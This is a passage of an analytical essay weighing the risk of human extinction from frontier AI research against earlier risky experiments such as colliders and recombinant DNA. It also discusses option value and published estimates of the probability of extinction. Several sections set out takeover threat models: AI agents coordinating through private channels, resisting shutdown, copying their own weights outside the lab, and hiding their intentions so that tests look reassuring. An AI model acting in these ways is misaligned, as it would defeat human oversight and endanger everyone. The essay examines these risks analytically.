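| Jaffe and colleagues | Moon, iron hitting iron at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 |
| Jaffe and colleagues | Moon, gold-like nuclei hitting iron at RHIC's energy | No useful bound |
| Dar and colleagues | Supernovae, if the Earth's destruction is fast | 1 in 50 million |
| Dar and colleagues | Stars, if it takes up to a billion years | 1 in 500,000 |

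These are upper bounds rather than estimates, and all are consistent with zero risk. They also rest on assumptions. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) played devil's advocate and found loopholes in both kinds of evidence. For example, a strangelet that lasted for a year could start a disaster on Earth but would decay in space long before it reached a star. Jaffe and colleagues accept that such loopholes exist but think they require contrived physics, and say their own confidence comes from theory. Kent agrees that if current theory is correct, the risk is exactly zero.

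The physicists who assessed RHIC's safety handled probability less well than physics. Dar and colleagues wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, but Kent points out that their bound would allow a high probability of destroying the Earth during that time. The first version of Brookhaven's review said that limits of about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 on the probability of catastrophe left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the committee tightened its calculations, dropped that language and declined to say what limit would be acceptable, a question Kent later addressed himself. Kent understands that the US government had authorised the experiment partly based on the first version, and he knows of no attempt to obtain approval again. RHIC began colliding gold nuclei in 2000.

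Critics of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which started up in 2008 at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, had a similar fear that it might create a microscopic black hole that would grow and swallow the Earth. CERN's management commissioned a review from Ellis, Giudice and colleagues. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), they calculated that cosmic rays had already produced collisions equivalent to about 100,000 LHC programmes on Earth and a billion on the Sun.

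A black hole made by a cosmic ray might shoot straight through the Earth, while one made in the LHC might be slow enough to stay, so the Earth's survival of cosmic rays does not by itself show that the LHC is safe. But white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even a fast black hole, and such stars still exist. Theory also predicted that tiny black holes would evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, although no experiment had directly confirmed this.

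In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, the legal scholar Johnson (2017) is suspicious of how this argument developed. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make black holes. Two years later, two teams showed that under certain assumptions the LHC could. A 2003 review for CERN then relied on Hawking radiation, until a pioneer of the theory questioned it in 2004. The evidence from dense stars came last. Johnson thinks these changes could be a sign that the researchers were working towards a fixed answer. But an honest review would also change as people found gaps in it, and the final argument was stronger than the first. Ellis gave better support for Johnson's suspicion when he told *Physics World* in 2010 that the safety reviews were "a foregone conclusion".

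### Why courts did not settle the question

Opponents of the LHC also went to court. An American case ended in August 2010 with the Ninth Circuit's appeal ruling, *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010). Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010) gives the judges' reasoning. They held that CERN owned and controlled the collider and that the US government was only an observer on its council, so a ruling against the American defendants would not have affected the collider. They also held that nobody had properly served CERN with the lawsuit.

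Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a woman's complaint that an atom smasher could end the world, ruling it inadmissible because she had not substantiated it (BVerfG, 2010). According to *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), the court found that she could not give a "coherent account" of how her fears would come true, and added that scientific opinion overwhelmingly saw no danger.

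Neither court tested the physics itself, and Johnson explains why judges would have found that difficult. Independent experts are scarce, because about half the world's particle physicists do research at CERN and many of the others know them. Four of the five people who wrote the 2008 review belonged to CERN's own theory division. A safety argument may also depend on facts that the experiment is meant to discover, such as whether space has hidden dimensions. When the calculated chance of disaster is tiny, the chance of an error in the calculation is much larger.

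Johnson advises judges to check experts for bias instead of trying to redo the science. They should ask whether the experts' careers depend on the answer, what pressures their community puts on them, and how many judgement calls their argument involves, since a simple argument leaves less room for bias. The same questions would suit a case against an AI company, where a court would have less trouble finding dissenting experts because some of the field's most prominent scientists have publicly warned of extinction.

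### Pauses and limits in biology

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, including some that would put genes from animal viruses into bacteria. They mainly worried that altered bacteria might spread cancer or resistance to antibiotics, which would be terrible but would not end humanity.

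About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide whether and how to resume recombinant DNA experiments. They had little experience with the technique and no natural evidence of safety comparable to the Moon's survival under cosmic rays. They agreed to resume most of the work under safeguards that became stricter as the suspected danger rose, including sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them, but kept the most dangerous experiments off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued binding guidelines for the research it funded, then relaxed them as evidence of safety accumulated. The pause had a clear purpose and a way to end, and it came before a large industry depended on the technique.

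Disputes over research that makes pathogens more dangerous have been harder to settle. In 2011 news emerged that two teams had altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread between mammals, and flu researchers then voluntarily paused such work for about a year. The US government stopped funding some of these experiments in 2014 and lifted that pause in 2017, with a special review for the riskiest. It issued a broader policy in May 2024. A year later President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for dangerous research of this type until officials had replaced that policy. US rules have mostly applied through federal grants, so they have restricted privately funded work less. The 2025 order also required officials to propose a way to close that gap. A similar system would do little to restrain frontier AI research, which companies mostly fund themselves.

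Mirror-image bacteria do not exist yet. Many biological molecules can take a left-handed or a right-handed form. Living things build their proteins and DNA almost entirely from one form of each, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in *Science* argued that nobody should create one without compelling evidence that it would be safe. They warned that the immune defences of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise it, and that few natural enemies might be able to control it. They thought making one was at least a decade away. They did not want to stop research on mirror-image molecules, some of which could make useful drugs. Researchers have since disagreed about whether to restrict intermediate steps towards a mirror bacterium.

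This is the closest precedent for stopping frontier AI research before anyone builds the dangerous system. But the 38 scientists had an easier case to make, because no large company's income depended on mirror bacteria and the expected benefits were small.

### How the precedents compare with AI

| Case | Known mechanism | Natural comparison | Settled theory | Single moment of decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
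| Trinity | Yes, nitrogen fusion | No close one | Mostly | Yes |
| Colliders | Yes, several | Yes, cosmic rays | Mostly, with gaps at the frontier | Nearly, the first run at a new energy |
| Recombinant DNA | Only in part | Partial, as genes also move between species in nature | No | No, many laboratories |
| Enhanced pathogens | Yes, a pandemic | Yes, and natural pandemics show the danger | Only in part | No, a decision for each experiment |
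| Mirror bacteria | Yes, in outline | None known | Only in part | Possibly, the creation of the first one |
| Superhuman AI | Yes, in outline | Humans and other species | No | No, many training runs and uses |

Physicists had specific reasons to expect that the atmosphere would not burn and that colliders would not destroy the Earth. Those reasons don't carry over to AI, which weakens these cases as evidence that the fear of AI is exaggerated. A nitrogen fire goes out if it loses more energy than it gains, but nobody has an equation for working out whether a given AI system would try to take control. Collider physicists could also point to the Moon, which has survived billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions, and AI has no similar natural test. The nearest natural comparison is probably our own species. Nielsen notes that humans have used their superior intelligence to wipe out many other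 species, often just because it was convenient.

Experts also judge AI differently from the earlier experiments. Bethe was certain that the atmosphere would not burn, and the physicists who reviewed the colliders found no danger in them, but some of the people running the AI experiment say that it could kill everyone.

In other ways, the comparison makes AI look more dangerous than it may be. Nobody could have put out a burning atmosphere, but an AI would probably need to take many steps to seize control, and people might notice some of them in time to stop it. Developers can also learn something from weaker models, whereas the bomb's designers had no small, survivable atmospheric fire to study.

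Compton could set a limit on the risk because there was one test and a few people could call it off. Nobody in AI is in that position, because several companies carry out a series of training runs, and each can tell itself that its next step adds little to the danger. There are more chances to stop than there were at Trinity, but nobody ever has to show that the whole undertaking is safe.

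## When a mistake could not be undone

Having many chances to stop helps only if people can still correct a mistake once they notice it. Writers on AI risk often call the mistakes they fear "irreversible", but the word has several meanings.

### Three senses of irreversible

In the most literal sense, an irreversible change is a permanent one. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) points out that every loss is irreversible in this sense, because time runs only one way. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets that afternoon back. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent too, but it calls for no special precautions.

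A change can also be irreversible because repairing it would cost too much. Sunstein sees this as a matter of degree, so the useful question is how much a repair would cost. People can restore a felled forest, for example, though it may be very expensive. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) adds cases where people can restore some of what they had, but not enough.

Some harms can't be undone because they kill everyone who could repair them. When an earthquake destroys a city, survivors and outsiders can rebuild it, and when a climber falls to her death, other climbers can study the accident. Human extinction would leave nobody to repair the damage or learn from the mistake.

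Extinction is irreversible in all three senses, but other AI disasters may not be. If a company publishes the weights of a weak model, copies may exist forever and do little harm. In Greaves's example of an oppressive regime that falls after forty years, people reverse the takeover, but with terrible losses. A practical test is whether the people affected could repair the damage without unbearable sacrifice. Extinction clearly fails that test, but whether the regime does is a matter of judgement.

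Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, treats irreversibility and catastrophe separately. He thinks that irreversibility in the ordinary sense mostly makes a harm more serious and is not enough to justify strong precautions. For example, a tiny permanent change in the climate would not justify expensive measures if it did no damage. When regulators don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is, he wants them to pay for the ability to prevent it later. For harms that could be catastrophic, he wants special precautions against the worst case.

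### What waiting is worth

The value of keeping a choice open is an old idea in economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, compared preserving a virgin redwood forest with opening it to loggers. Claude Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. In both cases, felling the forest can be postponed but not undone. If planners expect to learn more about the forest's value, keeping it has an extra benefit, called option value or quasi-option value. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages choose the irreversible course too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

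To apply this to AI, suppose a developer can build a system with a 0.99 probability of a gain of 10 and a 0.01 probability of a loss of 500. Waiting causes a loss of 2.

| Choice | Result if the system is safe (probability 0.99) | Result if it is dangerous (probability 0.01) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 10 | −500 | 4.9 |
| Wait, learn which case holds, build only if safe | 8 | −2 | 7.9 |
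| Wait, learn nothing, build anyway | 8 | −502 | 2.9 |
| Never build | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Building now has an expected value of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 500 = 4.9. Waiting is better if it reveals whether the system is dangerous, because the developer then avoids the loss of 500 and the expected value rises to 0.99 × 10 − 2 = 7.9, where 2 is the loss from delay. If waiting teaches nothing, the developer faces the same gamble later, and the value falls to 4.9 − 2 = 2.9. The case for waiting therefore depends entirely on learning. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* likewise states that delay gains nothing if people can't resolve their ignorance.

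Waiting can be worthwhile even if it only gives the developer time to run imperfect tests. Suppose the tests never raise a false alarm but catch a dangerous system only some of the time. With the numbers above, waiting is better than building now if the tests would catch the danger more than 40% of the time. At 40%, a clean result would lower the probability of danger only from 1% to about 0.6%.

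Real tests may be able to detect misalignment but not rule it out. Interpretability, for example, tries to work out from a model's internals what it is computing. James Henry's *Whatever the Odds* (2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment but says that "failure to do so tells us little".

If the loss is 50,000 instead of 500, building now is worth −490.1, and waiting for test results beats never building only if the tests catch the danger more than 98% of the time. Some people would object to putting any number on extinction. Sunstein describes a similar objection to pricing an endangered species, whose loss people regard as different in kind from a loss of money. He doesn't think this difference makes the species infinitely valuable or settles how much precaution to take.

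In the forest example, planners can have biologists study the forest before any logging begins. In other cases, only the irreversible act provides the information. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, give the example of offshore oil, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil to be worth extracting. They accept that this strengthens the case for some development. How much depends on how much development it takes to get the information.

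AI research includes both kinds of learning. Researchers can study existing models and work on theory without building anything more capable. But they may not be able to find out how a superhuman system behaves without building one, and the nearest equivalent to an exploratory well is building a somewhat weaker system. This is a good argument for continuing if the weaker system is safe to build and similar enough to a superhuman one to be informative. If the first system similar enough to be informative could also take control, building it might cause the disaster.

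The original results concerned all-or-nothing choices, but developers can also build a little at a time. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the advantage of keeping options open holds in more cases than economists generally recognised, though it can fail if people are very reluctant to shift benefits from one period to another. Even where option value exists, it may not be decisive. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth.

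### If the answers come too late

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He doesn't claim precision for this estimate, which reflects his view that several fundamental debates about AI remain open. He expects them to stay open until it is too late to change course, and he wants a pause now.

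Irving's proposal can be justified even if waiting teaches nothing and so has no option value. In the example above, if the probability of danger is 50%, building now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 500 = −245, so the developer shouldn't build whether or not waiting teaches anything. Building now is worse than never building once that probability exceeds about 2%, so someone who accepts Irving's estimate, and anything like these stakes, doesn't need option value to justify stopping.

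Learning still affects how long a pause should last. If researchers could settle the question during the pause, the plan would be worth 3, and the developer would have a reason to resume in the good case. If they learned nothing, the developer would never have a good time to resume, and the pause would become a permanent ban.

Irving's prediction may also depend on the pace of development. He expects the outcome to depend on what people do over the next two to ten years, and researchers who can't settle a dispute in three years might settle it in twenty. Irving is now chief scientist of Resolution, an organisation that studies how to align superintelligence. He would use a slowdown for more of this research, which makes sense only if more time can help.

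In the worked example, a single developer decides whether to build, but one company's restraint achieves much less if a rival builds the same system. In an interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Irving said that slowing down would be hard, but that one could probably list fewer than ten people whose agreement would be enough.

Waiting can also cause irreversible losses, such as the deaths of people whom a more capable AI might have cured. The example represents all these losses with a single number, 2, which a reader who thinks they are much larger can raise. If that number is above 5, waiting is no better than building now, even with perfect learning.

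### The first critical try

Many writers worry about a "first critical try", the first time a wrong assumption about an AI system would be fatal, so that nobody could learn from the error. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, cautions that, taken literally, this idea applies to almost everything. Someone who sips from a new bottle of water is making a critical try, because they could die if they are wrong to assume the water isn't poisoned. This doesn't bother anyone, because the assumption is almost certainly true. Carlsmith makes the same point about a small science experiment near a supervolcano. If the experiment somehow set off an eruption that killed everyone, nobody could learn from the mistake, but that is not much of a reason to cancel it.

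A critical try is therefore alarming only if failure is reasonably likely. The fact that no one could learn from extinction doesn't show that it is.

Carlsmith connects the first critical try to decisive strategic advantage, a position from which an AI system, or a group of them, would succeed in taking control from humanity if it tried. Until AIs have that advantage, they are too weak to take over. Afterwards, people's safety depends on what the AIs choose to do. People may not notice when this changes, and getting through it once wouldn't be enough, because later systems would be critical tries too.

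Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage.

| Kind | What it means | How people might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent could take over without help from other AI agents | Keep every agent weak relative to the rest of the world |
| Coordination | A group of AI agents could take over together and would be able to coordinate | Depend less on AI agents to restrain each other, and stop them from coordinating |
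| Short-term correlation | Humans would lose control if enough agents sought power within a short period, even separately | Very hard, because stopping the agents from coordinating isn't enough |
| Long-term correlation | The same, but over a long period | Easier, because people have more time to notice and correct each attempt |

Carlsmith thinks people should try to make sure that no AI can ever take over on its own, but that success could create another problem. Defending against a superhuman AI hacker may require superhuman AI defenders, and supervising an AI assistant that nobody understands may require another AI. The hacker, the defenders and the supervisors might then be able to take over together, even if none of them could do it alone. Carlsmith thinks people will probably come to rely on AI agents in this way if development continues unabated, although tools that humans can verify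 and AI systems that aren't agents could reduce the need.

One defence is to deny the agents any private way to communicate. The message board that OpenAI's agents used before the Hugging Face attack suggests this is harder than it sounds. A better test design might have stopped them from communicating, but far more capable agents would presumably be better at finding any remaining flaws.

Agents might also seek power at the same time without agreeing to. Carlsmith suggests that a war or natural disaster could give many of them an opportunity at once. Or one agent's open bid for power could prompt others to join in, because the attempt has weakened humanity or because they want a share of the gains.

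### Two lost spacecraft and a fallen country

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, argues that people underestimate how hard it is to succeed with only one try. He draws on two American missions to Mars.

The Viking 1 lander had been on Mars for six years when its battery began to deteriorate seriously. No technician could reach it, but its designers had built it to accept new software by radio in case it needed repairs. On 11 November 1982, engineers sent an update to protect the battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive corrections, and NASA never regained contact.

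NASA lost contact with Mars Observer, launched in 1992 at a cost of $813 million, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators thought it most likely that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve during the eleven-month flight, built up in the pipes and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the relevant physics and chemistry, had experience from earlier probes and could test equipment in a vacuum chamber. But no test on Earth reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in zero gravity.

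Yudkowsky compares precautions like Viking's software updates to the wings of an aeroplane, which hold it up but don't remove gravity. An off switch or a program that monitors an AI model may work well until it breaks. A superhuman AI, unlike a battery fault, might deliberately attack the switch or the monitor.

These are good examples of how a sensible backup can fail, but they don't show how often that happens. Yudkowsky chose missions that ended badly, and Viking 1 had worked on Mars for six years before it failed. He also thinks NASA's engineers were far more careful than AI companies are. If he's right, the spacecraft failures suggest that even good engineering isn't always enough, but how likely the AI companies are to fail depends on how hard alignment is.

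### Whether people can learn before it matters

The main reply to Yudkowsky is that AI developers get many tries before the critical one. Carlsmith points out that people can learn from failures that don't end the world, for example by catching an AI trying to take over. In a small example of such learning, Anthropic cut off web access in its internal tests after the incidents of 2026.

Yudkowsky replies that a project can allow only one attempt even if many of its parts can be retried. A shoe company can redesign a bad shoe, but its founders get only one chance to launch the business. He also imagines a French official in 1929 dismissing worries about the next war because French soldiers will get many chances to fight German soldiers. France then spent years building the Maginot Line, a chain of forts based on the lessons of the First World War. In 1940 the German army came through the Ardennes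 forest faster than French commanders had thought possible, and France fell.

He uses the same example to answer the argument that AI will improve gradually. The German army also crossed the border one battalion at a time, but that didn't give France time to rebuild its defences. Gradual progress helps only if people notice a problem and fix it before the next large increase in ability. Companies can release a new model in less time than Anthropic took to find its January security incident.

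Another reply is that power can stay spread out. If many people, institutions and AI systems could resist any one agent, a single misaligned system would be a serious but survivable problem. This reply works better against the unilateral kind of advantage than against the other kinds, because having many AI systems protects people only if most of them don't join the misaligned one.

People sometimes get difficult things right the first time, and Carlsmith gives the Moon landing as an example. He attributes such successes to earlier practice in settings that were less dangerous but similar enough to be useful. He sees the possibility that AI allows no such practice as a core part of the worry, separate from the fact that nobody can learn from extinction.

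The disagreement is therefore mainly about how well weaker or confined systems predict the behaviour of stronger ones. They may predict it poorly, because an AI that wants power but can't yet take it may behave well to avoid being caught. Tests on it would then look reassuring until it could take power. Irving lists the ability to conceal thoughts from humans among four skills that an AI would need to kill everyone, and considers it increasingly common in the most capable models, according to the summary of his essay in *Media Monitor* (2026). This ability makes clean test results less informative, though it isn't evidence that a model has a plan to hide.

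### Whether safety measures only postpone failure

If small failures teach people so much, preventing them may be a mistake. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne use this idea to argue that safety measures make AI more dangerous. They compare the situation to that of a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet off the ground and asks a friend for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will let her climb higher first, so the friend shouldn't give it to her.

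Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly happen at some point. The paper defines a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People shouldn't do something that they expect to make things worse.

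If all four premises are true, people shouldn't adopt safety measures. The three philosophers present this as a puzzle, since the reasoning seems sound but the conclusion is very implausible, and they ask which premise to reject.

An optimist would reject the first, arguing that safety could improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety measures depend on fallible people and equipment, and that near-perfect safety requires great precision while destruction doesn't. Even if protective and destructive abilities grew at the same pace, one would sometimes get ahead of the other by chance, and a late lapse would be worse than an early one. This is a serious problem for anyone who expects AI to become more powerful without limit, but less so for those who would stop at some level of ability, just as the climber could come down.

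The argument doesn't require failure to be certain, though. Suppose that without a safety measure, AI soon kills 10,000 people, which frightens governments into stopping its development for good. With the measure, there is no early disaster, but AI later has a 1% chance of killing everyone. With about 8 billion people alive, that is 80 million expected deaths, so the measure looks like a terrible choice.

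That result depends on what people do after the early disaster. If companies resumed work and ran the same 1% risk later, the safety measure would have saved 10,000 lives and changed nothing else. The argument is persuasive only if a small disaster would prevent a large one. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar objection, in which a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city. It would be absurd to let him destroy the village just so that the first attack is a small one. They accept this, but reply that an early disaster might make later ones less likely, and that AI that seems safe could attract more money and so become dangerous sooner. They agree that the overall effect is complicated.

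Their third premise also fits some safety measures much better than others. Training that only stops a model from showing bad behaviour could postpone failure as chalk does, because developers might trust the model with more power while its goals stayed the same. But monitoring and realistic tests often expose problems while they are still small. Researchers found the 2026 incidents by examining records of what the models had done, not because someone had died. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that some measures both prevent failures and soften them, like handles fixed to the cliff, and that their argument is harder to apply to these.

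### Where the points of no return might be

The first critical try is hard to identify in advance because it depends on whether an AI could win a conflict that hasn't happened. Several more visible changes could make later mistakes much harder to correct, and some could happen during research, before any release. Bengio and Stix (2025) warn in *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us* that companies' internal and often private AI development is itself a serious threat to society.

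**Systems that people cannot shut down.** An AI might resist being switched off by disabling the controls or by persuading staff to leave it running. This could happen before the AI is released to customers, most plausibly during testing or internal use, so research alone could cause it. At first, people might still be able to regain control at great expense, since governments could cut power to whole data centres. The loss of control would become fatal if the AI could also defend its power supply and kill the people trying to stop it. None of the 2026 incidents showed that a current model could do this.

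**Copies that cannot be recalled.** A thief could copy a model's weights, or a model could copy itself to outside computers. Irving's list of dangerous skills begins with hacking, which would let an AI take over computer systems and move between them. Carlsmith describes agents that escape from different laboratories at different times and multiply in separate countries without working together. Either theft or escape can happen during research, and theft requires no ability on the model's part. Copies of a weak model might be a lasting nuisance, like an old computer virus, but copies of a superhuman model could keep pursuing its goals after the developer deleted the original. Large models need a lot of specialised hardware, which should make it harder for copies to hide or multiply.

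Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, whether or not the release proves harmful. Publication is a separate choice by the developer, so research alone does not involve it. Once the weights are public, other people can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and someone may discover a dangerous use that tests before release missed.

An idea that makes powerful AI much easier to build is hard to take back once other people understand it, and publishing it spreads it faster and more widely. Secrecy offers only partial protection, because researchers change jobs and competitors may find the same idea independently. A research mistake can therefore be impossible to undo even if the work is purely theoretical and produces no dangerous system. Harm would still require someone to use the method, and governments could try to prevent that by controlling the necessary computing power.

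**Dependence on AI.** A society that relies on AI for its hospitals, power grids and armies might find it ruinous to switch the systems off, even if they didn't resist being shut down. Society can become this dependent only if AI is released, but a laboratory can become dependent before then if its staff need AI to write their code, check its safety and supervise other AI. METR's investigators already relied on AI agents to analyse the Hugging Face attack. People can reverse dependence if they keep the skills and equipment to manage without AI. But dependence usually grows through many small decisions that each save time or money, so there may be no clear point at which to stop before a company or country loses the ability to do without AI.

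## Whether the probability of extinction can be estimated

Whether research carries an extinction-level risk depends on a probability, which people arrive at in several ways. A measured frequency comes from counting, as when an insurer works out how many houses burn down each year. A model's output comes from a tested theory, as when physicists calculated limits on the probability of disaster from particle colliders. A considered judgement is the number a person settles on after weighing arguments and evidence that don't yield a calculation. Sometimes people have no number but can't rule the disaster out.

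Human extinction can happen only once, so there is no past frequency from which to calculate its probability. Requiring one would exempt research toward superhuman AI, along with everything else that could cause extinction. Requiring a tested theory would exempt the research scientists understand least. Including everything that hasn't been ruled out as a cause of extinction would exempt nothing, since nobody can strictly prove that even a new vacuum cleaner won't cause it. The remaining option is to accept considered judgement, provided it rests on a specific account of how the disaster could happen that critics haven't refuted. The well-known estimates for AI are all judgements of this kind.

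### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose a scientific report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this number holds only if the report's argument is sound. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. Either A is true or it isn't, so the total probability of X is the sum of the two cases:

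P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one, multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. This turns the sum into:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

The report gives only the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound, which is one in a billion. Ord and colleagues suppose, as an example, that the argument looks very solid, with a one in a thousand chance of a flaw, and that the chance of catastrophe is only one in a thousand even if the argument is flawed. The overall probability of catastrophe is then 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or just over one in a million. This is about a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

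The chance that the report's argument is flawed may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the same scrutiny as papers in top journals. An argument can fail because its background theory is inadequate, because its model leaves out something important, or because someone miscalculates. About 1–2% of drug doses in hospitals are wrong, even though such mistakes can kill. A second, independent argument helps because both would have to fail.

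The same formula lowers very high estimates. Suppose someone thinks the probability of extinction is 0.9 if the main argument for AI doom is sound and 0.05 if it isn't, and gives the argument an even chance of being sound. The total is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.475, about half the 0.9 that the argument implies by itself.

| Chance that the doom argument is sound | Total risk, if the risk otherwise is 5% | Total risk, if the risk otherwise is 0.1% |
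|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81.5% | 81.0% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 45.1% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 1.0% |

A sceptic who puts the probability of extinction from AI below 1% has to be about 99% sure that the argument fails, and also think that AI is very unlikely to cause extinction in another way, such as through misuse. Doubting the argument isn't enough to justify an estimate that low, though a sceptic might have good grounds for both beliefs.

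### What people have estimated

Katja Grace and colleagues ran the best-known survey in 2023, putting several differently worded questions to 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that 1,321 of them answered the most general question about extinction. Their median answer was 5%, but the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity that included subject experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events.

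Kauk asked 241 language models the general question from the 2023 survey. The audience at a Harvard event answered a slightly different version, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Several researchers have also given personal estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) describes the conditions attached to three of these estimates, and The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports Neel Nanda's estimate.

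| Who answered | Outcome | Period or condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Other researchers in the same survey | The same, caused by human inability to control AI | None | Median 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Median 3% |
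| Harvard audience, before the event | Extinction or severe disempowerment | "Unimpeded" | Median between 40% and 60% |
| 241 language models, 2026 | Same as the first row | None | Median 10% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Extinction | Within ten years | Over 10% |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | Extinction | None stated | At least 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, Resolution | Everyone dies | None stated | About 50% |
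| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | Reportedly 70% |

Many of these numbers are estimates of different things. Hubinger and Irving could agree completely if both thought most of the danger was more than ten years away. Williams's figure leaves out the possibility that governments step in, which an unconditional estimate has to include. The researchers' 5% covers permanent disempowerment as well as death, so it is closer to an estimate of existential catastrophe than of extinction.

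Wording affects estimates even within a single survey. Disempowerment caused by a failure to control AI is only one kind of disempowerment caused by AI, so it can't be more probable, yet its median estimate was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent, but the gap suggests that many answers were rough. In another question in the series, researchers assume that human-level AI will exist and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes. The worst is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", as quoted on the Manifold prediction market *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*. Because extinction is only an example, someone could put 10% on that outcome while thinking mostly of permanent tyranny.

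Experts sometimes misread one another's numbers too. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, which presents the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts, the institute had to reword a report that gave a 23% probability of rapid progress. The 23% was the experts' average guess at how much of the panel would say the world in 2030 most resembled a scenario of rapid progress.

The choice of respondents matters at least as much. People who go to a public event about AI risk are probably more worried than most, which may explain much of the Harvard result. Similarly, a comment on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, an older poll of 44 people, notes that three earlier anonymous surveys produced lower averages on similar questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggests that the 2023 survey may have been biased towards alarm. In AI Impacts'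 *FAQ*, the survey's lead author replies that people have underrated the survey because they misunderstood its method.

The language models' estimates vary far less than the researchers' do, but they aren't 241 independent estimates. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating their training data, which includes published expert polls. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave somewhat higher estimates, but this doesn't show that their estimates are more accurate.

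Other recent statements contain no probability of extinction. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development. A researcher could favour this policy because of cyberattacks or unemployment while thinking extinction very unlikely.

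None of these figures measures the risk of a particular training run. If a 10% risk over a decade were spread evenly over 100 independent runs, each would carry a risk of about one in 950, but the risk is probably concentrated in the runs that produce the most capable systems. Common Dreams, a news site, quotes Hubinger as saying "the risk from present models is low", which is compatible with his estimate for the next ten years. A high overall estimate therefore doesn't show that every piece of frontier research is an experiment with extinction-level risk.

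### The objection that the numbers are too unreliable

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that nobody has a sound method for estimating the probability of extinction from AI. They considered three ways to estimate a risk. Counting past cases requires a reference class, meaning a set of events similar enough to the one in question, and they saw none for extinction from AI. Calculation requires a tested theory, such as the laws of motion astronomers use to predict an asteroid's path, and there isn't one for AI either. Personal judgement deserves trust if the forecaster has a good track record, but nobody has a track record at predicting extinction.

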